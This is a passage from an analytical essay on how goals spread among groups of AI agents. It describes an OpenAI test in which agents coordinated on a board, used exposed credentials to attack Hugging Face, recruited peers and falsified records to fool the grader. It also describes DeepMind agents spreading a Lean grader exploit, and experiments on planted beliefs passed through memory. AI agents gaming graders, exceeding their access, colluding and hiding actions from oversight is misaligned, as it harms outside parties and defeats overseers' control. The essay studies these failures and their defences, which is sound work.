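With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Even in the consultancy, a few Opus 4.5 organisations produced proposals with very low ethics scores. Shen and colleagues found a large gap with another Claude model, Sonnet 4, but no consistent one with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and organisations running GPT-5 mini often couldn't format their emails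 properly.

Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists in some realistic settings. Their evidence supports that claim, but not a general law that groups behave worse. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that training individual models better can remove much of the problem, but a developer would have to test the group to find out whether it had.

### When agents correct one another

Several agents can also be safer than one. Suppose that a second agent in the invented hospital checks every handover and restores a lost limit nine times out of ten. The chance of losing the limit at each handover falls from 0.02 to 0.002, and the chance that it survives 100 handovers rises from 0.13 to 0.82. This calculation again assumes independence, which this time makes the group look safer. A checker built on the same model may overlook the same limit, and a checker that only runs existing tests, like Shen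 and colleagues' reviewers, won't catch a limit nobody wrote a test for.

Keeping agents' work separate helps with some tasks. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a game, those running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes and then abandoned most of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because they rarely edited one another's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. In the invented fleet, each robot could be given its own floor, but the robots would still have to share the lifts.

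Anthropic has also tested whether an agent can catch a bad source by comparing it with others. A listener had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

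Correction is harder when one member knows the truth and the rest already agree on something else. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together showed which option was right. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups make the same mistake for the same reasons. Members don't volunteer what only they know, or they give way once the others seem to agree.

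## How a self-generated goal spreads through a group

A goal that one agent adopts can spread to others through the same channels as requests, reports and finished work. In the hypothetical hospital, a robot that has started holding a lift might tell the robots it meets that this saves time. Whether the habit dies out or spreads to the whole fleet depends largely on how many robots the first one tells and how many of those copy it.

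### A threshold for spreading

Suppose each agent that adopts the goal reaches k others, and each of those adopts it with probability p. One adopter then leads to kp new adopters on average, those lead to (kp)² more, and so on. If kp is below 1, the number of new adopters shrinks each round and the goal dies out, but if kp exceeds 1, the number tends to grow.

Suppose each lift-holding robot in the invented fleet tells 20 others. If each listener adopts the habit with probability 0.04, kp is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, and the expected number of robots that ever adopt it, including the first, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. If the probability is 0.10, kp is 20 × 0.10 = 2, and the expected numbers of new adopters in successive rounds are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a fleet of 100, this doubling soon slows because more of the listeners already have the habit. If each adopter tells 20 robots at random, the habit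 typically stops spreading at about 80 robots. Someone testing one robot at a time could easily miss the difference between adoption probabilities of 0.04 and 0.10.

Even above the threshold, the habit may not spread. With p at 0.10, the first robot has a 12% chance of persuading none of its 20 listeners, and the habit has about an 18% chance of dying out in some early round.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same threshold as a number of contacts. An idea tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others, which is 25 if p is 0.04 and 10 if p is 0.10.

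The model simplifies by giving every adopter the same reach, but an agent that writes on a shared message board reaches everyone who reads the board later. With 1,200 readers, kp exceeds 1 if more than one reader in 1,200 adopts the goal. The model also keeps p fixed, although agents may be readier to adopt a goal that others around them have adopted. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that this kind of conformity can drive a population of individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state. If a few early adopters were enough to raise p from 0.04 to 0.10 in the invented fleet, a habit that would normally die out could take hold if it gained those adopters by chance.

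Goals can change as agents pass them on, and some agents may oppose them. Several agents may also arrive at the same goal independently, which can be mistaken for spread.

### From a test to an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. In each task, an agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but within a week about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

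*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account. Two of the researchers are from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had AI agents read most of this material, and those agents made mistakes, so the findings about motives are less certain than the counts of agents.

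The attack came at the end of a series of goals:

| Date in July | Goal | Why agents adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Solve the task | Their instructions set it |
| 8 | Find help | Many had a task that was impossible |
| 8–9 | Pass the grader without solving the task | They had no honest way to pass |
| 9 | Learn how the grader works | They thought it would reject answers obtained the wrong way |
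| 10–11 | Attack Hugging Face | They hoped to find information about the grader there |

A person gave the agents only the first goal in the table. Each later goal served the one before it, so an agent could move from the first to the last without acquiring a new final aim.

The agents found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. One of them, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, concluded that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas late on 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The group soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. But the agents had read the research paper describing the test and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer.

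They were wrong, because OpenAI had not implemented that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The last two goals in the table therefore depended on a false belief, which spread along with the goals. PHASEONE10841 included it as a known fact in the notes it passed to its successor.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it got access to data on the company's servers, and another agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board. Participation in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that phase. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

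Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The classifier found that 97 hoped to learn about the grader and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent or were taking a share of divided work, and 21 were thinking of helping their peers or the group. Most seem to have joined because they expected the attack to help with a problem they already had.

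The group didn't stop on its own. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### Coordinators, recruits and refusals

The successor to PHASEONE10841 had the same task but a much larger budget, so it could run longer. Although no person had appointed it coordinator, it began to organise the other agents and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received these assignments often passed parts of them on. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, they could trace work given to nine of them back to this coordinator.

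Other agents coordinated most of the attack, but the successor sent some assignments in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. It seems to have abandoned the attack when its helpers found no connection, but the other agents continued.

The group could learn about the grader from some experiments, but these were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The successor made several long-running agents recruiters, to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruit agreed and then tried to delay by two hours. Its recruiter argued that the recruit had already spoiled its own chance of passing and that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit reasoned that it ought to keep its promise and appears to have gone ahead. An agent that volunteered gave up the one goal a person had set it for a goal that came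 from other agents.

Not every agent made that choice. One had proposed a type of experiment that many others then tried, but it called off its own after judging that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

Outright refusals to join the attack were rare. One agent recognised another's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out. A second decided not to delete or restart the company's machines but went on using stolen credentials. When a third asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a data set, another agent vetoed the request as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the third agent obeyed. The group had developed vetoes to stop its members from interfering with one another, and in this case a veto also stopped something harmful.

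Many agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Wijk and colleagues found that three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, mostly to deceive the grader and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, only rarely to deceive people.

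### How far July generalises

ExploitGym gave many of its agents a strong reason to cheat. Its developers intended its target programs to be attackable through the flaw named in each task, but they estimate that 30% to 40% are not.

OpenAI had also removed some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that ran about 5% of the agents. Anderson adds that OpenAI had disabled its monitoring systems for these tests.

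The other 95% or so ran on an internal research model. OpenAI's report, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, describes this model as trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. OpenAI says most of its training and testing keeps agents apart but that some lets them delegate work and communicate. According to Anderson, the company believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent did much to make them defer to others. These agents may have treated a message from an unknown sender as an instruction because training had taught them to.

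The agents on the board were also self-selected, since most of those that found it were already looking for a way to cheat. They numbered 1,200 out of at least 20,000, or no more than 6%, and the adoption rate of over 90% applies only to them. Nobody knows what the remaining agents would have done if they had found the board.

The attack might never have happened if the test had been solvable, the usual safeguards had been in place, or the agents had understood the grader correctly, so the incident is a poor guide to how often groups of agents will behave this way. But no person gave the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, and hundreds of them adopted it within hours.

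### One hundred agents and a flawed grader

A case that Google DeepMind published in September 2026 involved less self-selection, because all the agents worked together from the start. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, both describe it. DeepMind had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents try to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could use a public board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. Their instructions forbade trying to get around the checks.

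In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems properly. Then one agent found it could change the meaning of a conjecture's symbols so that a trivial statement passed as the real one. The grader accepted these false proofs and the system put them in the library, where agents looking for good techniques found them and copied the method. Agents later also shared it in messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

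There were exactly 100 agents, so the published percentages are also head counts:

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the exploit |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed it |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 14 (37%) used it, compared with over 90% of the agents on OpenAI's board. Self-selection probably explains some of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the two groups also differed in model, training and task.

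The converts show why p doesn't stay fixed. Some saw that false proofs kept passing and decided the threat of punishment was a bluff. The contest also penalised slow work, because each problem closed as soon as one agent submitted an accepted proof. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a cheat, and every new cheat left fewer problems for the agents still working honestly.

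The whistleblowers used the same channels to resist. One checked the library, realised what had happened and warned three others privately. Another confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, announced it on the public board and filed a bug report. But nobody at DeepMind was reading the reports during the run, and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise a cheat. The researchers would fill that gap with formal sanctions.

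In July none of the agents on OpenAI's board tried to tell a human, while 24 of DeepMind's agents objected to what their peers were doing. One likely reason is that DeepMind had provided a way to complain. Some of OpenAI's agents thought of reporting what they saw but gave up because they saw no way to do it. Openness also had a drawback, since the library that exposed the false proofs had first spread them. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it doesn't seem to have been a fluke.

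### Copying or coincidence

In both cases the records show agents picking up an idea from other agents. The evidence is often weaker. Between 24 May and 2 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a timed test on research questions wrote thousands of entries on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, and Clark reports that they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

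Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, analysed 14,591 saved revisions of the wiki's pages along with its server logs. The agents settled on common message formats within a day, which looks as if the formats spread between them. Among newcomers who saw none of the usual coordination labels on the first page they wrote to, 40.2% of those who later used a label had earlier requested another page that carried one, compared with 31.7% of those who never used a label. Lütje first took this difference as evidence that the labels passed from agent to agent, but later withdrew the claim because agents of the same kind may choose similar pages and labels without copying each other.

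At least one such coincidence seems to have happened in the July incident too. Two agents independently thought of a personal mailbox on the board, about five hours apart, and only the second version caught on.

Coordination on the wiki also had no clear benefit. Lütje looked at 510 groups of agents whose progress left a visible trace and found no robust link between how much they coordinated and how far they got. These traces don't show whether the answers were correct, and few agents could be shown to have received an answer in advance, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit. Still, it seems a practice can become common in a group without helping the agents that take it up.

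### Experiments on contagion

Researchers can measure p directly by planting a goal and tracking how it spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues did this with "mind viruses", ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They put one agent with an implanted belief into a team of six agents working on software. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the view that AI systems should dominate humans, and an automated search refined their wording until they spread well.

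Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily than harmful ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash were all susceptible to the belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. In runs where the first agent could contact only one other, which could then contact the rest of the team, the belief usually failed to spread beyond the second agent. Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now.

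Anderson reads this as evidence that contagion is currently easy to prevent, though he suspects that realistic contagion is hard to simulate. His doubt is reasonable, because a love of whales doesn't help an agent write software, whereas the exploits in the OpenAI and DeepMind cases promised to help agents with their own tasks. A warning may work much less well against a goal that the recipient has its own reasons to adopt. DeepMind's agents were plainly told not to cheat, but the converts stopped obeying once they saw cheating succeed. Chang, Luss and colleagues similarly found, in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, that models became more antisocial after playing games that set private gain against the common good, especially with malicious partners, and that restating the models' instructions did not do enough to prevent this.

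A goal can also pass between agents that never run at the same time. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, using 11 models and 20 scenarios. They prompted the first agent with a harmful aim, such as leaking confidential data, but gave it no means to carry out that aim. The agent could write notes to a memory that lasted between sessions. A second agent then read the notes. It had ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, but it also had the means to carry out the harmful aim.

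The second agent carried out the harmful goal in 58% of runs when the prompt stated it outright, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about. Some goals persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

Das and colleagues also compared defences on a common set of 156 pairings of scenario and model:

| Defence | Runs in which the second agent acted on the goal |
|---|---|
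| None | 71% |
| An AI auditor checks each note | 34% |
| No memory tool | 11% |

Without the memory tool, the first agents often wrote the goal to an ordinary file instead. Even an 11% chance that a later agent carries out the goal could matter if many agents use the same files. If 20 later agents had the opportunity, about two would carry it out on average. None of them would need to pass the goal on, because new agents would keep reading the file.

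These experiments measure how a harmful goal spreads after someone has supplied it. When Das and colleagues left the goal out of the first agent's prompt, nothing spread, so the results don't show how often agents would start the spread themselves. Redwood Research puts more weight on spread between AI systems than Papadopoulos and colleagues do. Its *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such spread during deployment is the most plausible near-term way for models to end up consistently working against their developers.

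### Whether groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of agents outside human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. He gives three mechanisms, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and accepts that the July incident is mixed evidence for them.

Which groups form depends on which agents look for help. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others because it is more likely to fail alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 agents have modest goals and get stuck 5% of the time, while ten have ambitious goals and get stuck half the time. If agents look for help when they get stuck, an average of 4.5 agents with modest goals and five with ambitious goals will do so. The ambitious agents are then 10% of the population but 53% of the agents trying to form a group.

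As this account predicts, agents in July mostly looked for others after getting stuck. But they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and they had the same modest goal as every other agent, to pass the test. Anderson expects this to change as agents become more capable, because those that still get stuck will increasingly be those attempting the most.

If agents in a group occasionally acquire new goals, the more ambitious goals should spread furthest, because they give agents more reason to seek influence over others. In July the agents were still trying to satisfy the grader when the attack ended, so their final aim had not drifted in this way. But within three days their methods escalated from asking strangers for ideas to breaking into a company. Anderson's argument is about goals, but the escalation in methods may matter just as much to anyone outside the group.

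Papadopoulos and colleagues found drift in the opposite direction. They ran chains of up to ten steps, in which each agent met the next, passed on the idea in its own words and then lost its memory of the conversation. Many ideas became milder. A call for AI supremacy turned into a wish to keep a protocol running until humans gave further orders, and a plea for American dominance became a remark about relying on a common type of computer system. The weaker versions spread just as well. Ideas kept their content better when they included an instruction to copy the text word for word. The ideas that spread best may therefore be those that agents accept easily, which aren't necessarily the most ambitious. But these agents had no large project that an ambitious goal would have helped, so the experiment doesn't rule out Anderson's kind of drift elsewhere.

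According to the selection argument, if people or accidents keep removing groups, the survivors will be the most persistent and best hidden. Anderson points out that OpenAI wiped an earlier message board without detecting it and that agents later built a new one. But the wipe on 6 July erased all the messages, so no goal could have survived on the board. The simpler explanation is that new agents, most of them running on the same model and facing similar tasks, had the same idea again. Training could also have played a part. OpenAI's agents had been using such boards during training since May, and one of the models in training at that time later drove the attack. Anderson doesn't expect this had a large effect, but he thinks the effect could grow if similar incidents keep entering the training data.

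There seems to have been little pressure to keep the earlier board hidden, either. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided there was no need to stop the test.

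## The dilemma between agents' autonomy and human goals

People could prevent many of these failures by approving every action before an agent takes it. Suppose each of the 100 robots in the invented fleet makes ten choices an hour about lifts, routes and waiting, and staff need 15 seconds to check each one. The checks would take more than four hours of staff time every hour, and robots would stand idle in the corridors while they waited for approval. Without checks, the robots can respond immediately to what they see, but they can also act on goals that nobody approved.

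Restricting agents wastes what they know, but leaving them free risks letting them depart from their designers' goals. Economists have a simple model of delegation for comparing these two drawbacks.

### Why people want agents to decide for themselves

The need for autonomy is clearest in spacecraft. Wan and colleagues explain that controllers on Earth can't direct a distant craft step by step because messages take too long to arrive, the link carries too little data to show much of what is happening on board, and contact is sometimes lost. Constant supervision is also expensive.

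The European Space Agency proposed a spacecraft that could continue its mission alone when contact failed, but Wan and colleagues argue that it would have had little real autonomy. Ground staff would write its entire master schedule, leaving the craft to fill in details, and it could recover only from failures its designers expected. Ground control could also bypass the onboard software and command the instruments directly, which would waste the craft's better information about its own situation.

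*Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais) describes a similar trade-off for uncrewed vehicles. Manual control usually inspires confidence but gives the operator a heavy workload, while fully autonomous agents are often less reliable in uncertain surroundings. The paper adds that keeping an operator involved doesn't always give the best performance or safety either. Designers are also least able to write instructions in advance for uncertain surroundings, so people tend to need autonomous agents most where those agents are most likely to make mistakes.

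An agent's autonomy can cause problems even if the agent isn't selfish. *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption* (Falcone, 2000) describes "collaborative conflicts", which arise because an agent wants to help its client more fully than the client asked. For example, a robot in the hypothetical hospital might hold a lift for a nurse coming down the corridor, which would keep a patient waiting on another floor.

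### A model of delegation

In many organisations a manager has the authority to decide, but a subordinate has the information. Bengt Holmstrom published the standard model of this problem in 1984, and *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes its assumptions. The principal, who delegates the decision, chooses which actions to permit. The agent then observes the situation and picks the permitted action it likes best. The principal can't use payments to influence the choice.

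Suppose a robot in the invented fleet has to hold a lift door while it unloads. The right length of time to hold the door, θ, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 minute. Only the robot knows θ, because only it can see its load and who is waiting. If it holds the door for y minutes, the hospital's loss is (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The robot prefers to hold the door for θ + b minutes, where b is its bias. If b is 0.2, it always wants to hold the door 12 seconds too long.

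The staff could give a fixed order, let the robot choose freely, or let it choose up to a cap of 1 − b, which is 48 seconds here:

| Rule | Average cost | Average cost at b = 0.2 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold for 30 seconds | 1/12 | 0.083 | 17 seconds |
| Choose freely | b² | 0.040 | 12 seconds |
| Choose freely up to the cap | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.029 | 10 seconds |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, converted to seconds. The fixed order has an average squared error of 1/12, the variance of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot with a free choice is always wrong by b, so its average squared error is b².

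Under the cap, the robot holds the door for as long as it prefers whenever θ is below 1 − 2b, or 36 seconds. This adds (1 − 2b)b² to the average loss. For any higher θ, it holds the door for 48 seconds, which is between 12 seconds too long and 12 seconds too short, and this adds 2b³/3. The total average loss is b² − 4b³/3. The best cap is 48 seconds because the robot reaches it only when the right time is between 36 and 60 seconds, and 48 is the middle of that range.

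Bounded autonomy therefore beats both extremes in this example. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that no other deterministic rule does better. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that adding chance doesn't help either.

How much the cap helps depends on the bias. At b = 0.05, it reduces the loss under free choice by only about 7%. At b = 0.3, the loss is 0.090 under free choice, which is worse than under the fixed order, but 0.054 under the capped rule. By b = 0.5, the best cap has fallen to 30 seconds and the robot always holds the door for exactly that long, so it has no discretion left.

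If the right time were always between 15 and 45 seconds, the loss would be only 0.021 under the fixed order and still 0.040 under free choice. Delegation is generally more useful when the situation is harder to predict, though Anesi and Seidmann construct an exception.

In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a more general version of the model. They find that letting the agent choose within a range is best when its preferences are close enough to the principal's. In other cases, the principal may do better by forbidding intermediate actions.

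Anesi and Seidmann show that such gaps are useful when only a few situations are possible. In their example, a judge suspects that a jury will compromise on a lesser charge. If the defendant may have committed murder but definitely did not commit manslaughter, the judge tells the jury not to convict of manslaughter. Similarly, suppose the invented robot either has nothing to unload or needs a full minute, and the staff let it stay for either 0 or 60 seconds. A robot with nothing to unload would like to stay for 12 seconds, but it prefers leaving at once to staying for 60. It therefore makes the right choice every time, despite its bias.

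### The cost of keeping the last word

The staff might prefer to hear the robot's request and then decide for themselves. But if the robot asks for 22 seconds, the staff can infer that 10 would be right, so they would want to give it 10. Once the robot expects this, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the staff learn less from its requests.

Goltsman and colleagues show that if the principal is free to ignore any request, the lowest possible average loss is b(1 − b)/3, even with a neutral mediator passing on messages. At b = 0.2, that loss is 0.053, compared with 0.040 when the robot chooses freely. In this model, keeping the final say on every decision is better than letting the robot choose freely only if b is above 0.25.

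The capped rule avoids this loss only because the staff have committed to accepting any choice below the cap. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) find that when principals can only partly make this commitment, a cap is still best if the bias is small. The loss comes from overruling routine choices, which gives the agent a reason to hide what it knows, so none of this is an argument against an emergency stop.

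### What the model assumes

The staff need to know the robot's bias to set the cap. If they set it at 48 seconds but the robot's real bias is 24 seconds, the average cost is 0.088, slightly worse than with the fixed order. If the robot tends to leave too early, the cap has no effect.

The cap also has to be enforceable, because a robot that ignores it is choosing freely again. A robot that follows it exactly might still hold the door for 48 seconds, release it for a moment and hold it again, because the staff limited each hold when they meant to limit how long patients wait. The model assumes that the principal can already measure whatever matters, which isn't true of an implicit goal.

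The model also assumes that the agent's goal never changes. Suppose that the robot stops caring about θ and wants to hold the lift for as long as it can. Under the cap, it then stays for 48 seconds every time, and the average cost is 0.173, more than twice that of the fixed order. If it were allowed a full minute, the cost would be 0.333, so the cap still prevents about half the harm. But delegation is no longer worthwhile, because the robot has stopped using its information for something close to the hospital's purpose.

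This is a serious limitation for agents with goal autonomy. A limit based on the original goal of OpenAI's agents in July would have been out of date within four days. The model provides good support for bounded autonomy when an agent has a stable, known bias, but much weaker support when the agent can set its own goals.

### When many agents decide together

Groups of agents might seem to offer a way out, because individual mistakes can cancel. Suppose the invented hospital asks n robots how long a lift should wait and uses the average of their answers. Each robot answers θ + b + e, where e is an error that averages zero and has variance v. If ρ is the correlation between any two robots' errors, the average cost is

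b² + v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With b = 0.2 and a typical random error of 18 seconds (v = 0.09), the formula gives:

| Number of robots | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.130 |

If the errors are independent, using 100 robots almost eliminates them, and nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the shared bias. If the errors are partly shared, no number of robots can bring the cost below 0.085, which is still worse than the fixed order of 30 seconds. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so a fleet of them is likely to be closer to the right-hand side of the table.

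The calculation also assumes that the robots answer honestly. A robot that wanted a longer wait than the others could exaggerate to raise the average.

Agents' actions often add up instead of being averaged. If 100 robots each hold the same lift 12 seconds too long once an hour, their shared bias takes up 20 minutes of lift time every hour. Independent errors of 18 seconds would typically change that total by only about three minutes, because many of them cancel.

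### How much autonomy to grant

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone treat autonomy as something people can adjust. *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001) emphasises four things that affect it: how much of the task the client leaves unspecified, whether the agent may reopen negotiations, how much and what kind of control the client keeps, and how strong the delegation is. A client can therefore leave the plan open and still watch the work closely. The agent may also expand or restrict its own autonomy, for instance because it has become more or less confident in itself.

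Luck and colleagues compare adjustable autonomy to training an employee, who works under supervision at first and gets more freedom as trust grows. They also point out that the main difficulty is knowing when to change the agent's level of autonomy. Someone has to decide how often to check the agent or rely on it to ask for help. A weekly check might suit a robot whose bias grows slowly, but it would have been too slow for DeepMind's false proofs, which spread in under half an hour. Adjustable autonomy seems the most practical of these positions, provided people can notice problems as quickly as they develop.

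Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* for a firm upper limit on agents' autonomy. They rank agents by how much control the AI model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between set paths, picks tools, or decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance.

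Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values. They conclude that risks to safety, security and privacy grow because people hand over more control. More autonomy can also make an agent more helpful and efficient, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous agents that people can reliably override. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

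The delegation model supports their preference for a middle course, at least when the bias is moderate. But their conclusions about risk come from reviewing research and products, not from measuring what happens at each level. Their limit also applies to code, not goals. A ban on full autonomy, as they define it, would stop a robot in the invented hospital from writing a new program, even to carry out a delivery exactly as staff intended. It would still allow a robot that used only the functions its makers supplied but adopted the goal of holding a lift.

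Another view is that agents with the right values pose no dilemma. In the model, a robot with b = 0 always makes the right choice, so any restriction that changes its choice can only do harm. Luck and colleagues come close to this view in proposing to build motivations into agents, as do Wan and colleagues in proposing a spacecraft with a fixed core of human goals. Wan and colleagues argue that the core must stay fixed because the spacecraft judges its results against targets, and if it could change all of them at will, it would have nothing left by which to judge the change.

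The argument is sound if the values are right, but that is difficult to ensure. Designers who forgot about patients would build the omission into the core, where it would be hard to correct. Even a robot with good values (b = 0) causes a loss if it misjudges θ. Well-meaning agents can also fail as a group, as the drivers trained on different road rules did. Luck and colleagues themselves warn that agents able to set their own goals could be very dangerous in control of tanks or missiles, and they call for extreme caution and extensive testing wherever safety is critical.

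Some people would accept less control over agents in return for the benefits of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues summarise several arguments for full autonomy, including that it could help researchers understand human intelligence and that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Supporters of artificial general intelligence, which some researchers expect to be fully autonomous, hope it will help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should remain under some human control.

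In the delegation model, this trade can be reasonable. Free choice is better than a fixed order whenever the bias b is below about 0.29, and when b is very small, a cap may not be worth enforcing. But the worst possible mistake in that model is holding a lift door for a minute too long or too short, and it doesn't affect the next decision. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom to give an agent whose rare mistakes can't be undone.

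People are also making this trade without knowing the bias. Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, says experienced agent builders are horrified that ordinary users give their passwords and credit cards to systems nobody has validated. Those users at least risk mainly their own money. In the hypothetical hospital, the wards would get their supplies sooner, but patients would wait longer for the lifts because of a rule they had no part in choosing.

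## Deriving agents' goals from a stated human purpose

A cap on how long a robot may hold a lift helps little once the robot's goal changes. Another approach lets agents set their own goals, as long as each follows from a purpose people have stated. Baldassarre and colleagues, who study intrinsically motivated robots, published a framework for this in 2024 and reworked it in April 2025 as *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*. They define a purpose as what people want a robot to learn, do or avoid, regardless of the setting.

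### From purposes to goals

The framework has three levels: people's purposes, the robot's desires, and the different goals that each desire leads to in different settings. Some desires are needs, which the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged or learning something new. Others are missions, which the robot learns while it operates, mainly to represent what its users want. A robot might also create its own missions as steps towards other desires, though Baldassarre and colleagues think this would require very capable algorithms.

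The invented hospital's managers could use the framework like this:

| Level | Where it comes from | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People | Supplies arrive within 30 minutes, and no patient waits more than a minute for a lift |
| Need | The designer | Keep the battery charged |
| Mission | Learned by the robot | Deliver within 30 minutes, and leave no lift call unanswered for more than a minute |
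| Goal | The mission, applied to one building | Supplies on the third floor, lift empty |

Baldassarre and colleagues make a purpose precise by expressing it in a purpose space, a set of quantities that people care about. If the purpose is to have apples in a basket on the table, the quantities could be the number of apples and the basket's distance from the table. In the invented hospital, they would be the delivery time t and the longest patient wait w, both in minutes. A utility function gives each point (t, w) a value, such as 1 if t ≤ 30 and w ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise. The purpose, written P* here, is the set of points whose utility is not zero. Points with negative utility are ones to avoid.

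People and robots perceive the same world differently. When the world is in state s, people observe q(s), and a function p places that observation in the purpose space. The robot's sensors give o(s), and a function m places that reading in the robot's own mission space, where the set M* represents its mission. In this simplified notation, each side picks out a set of states:

S(people) = {s : p(q(s)) is in P*}

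S(robot) = {s : m(o(s)) is in M*}

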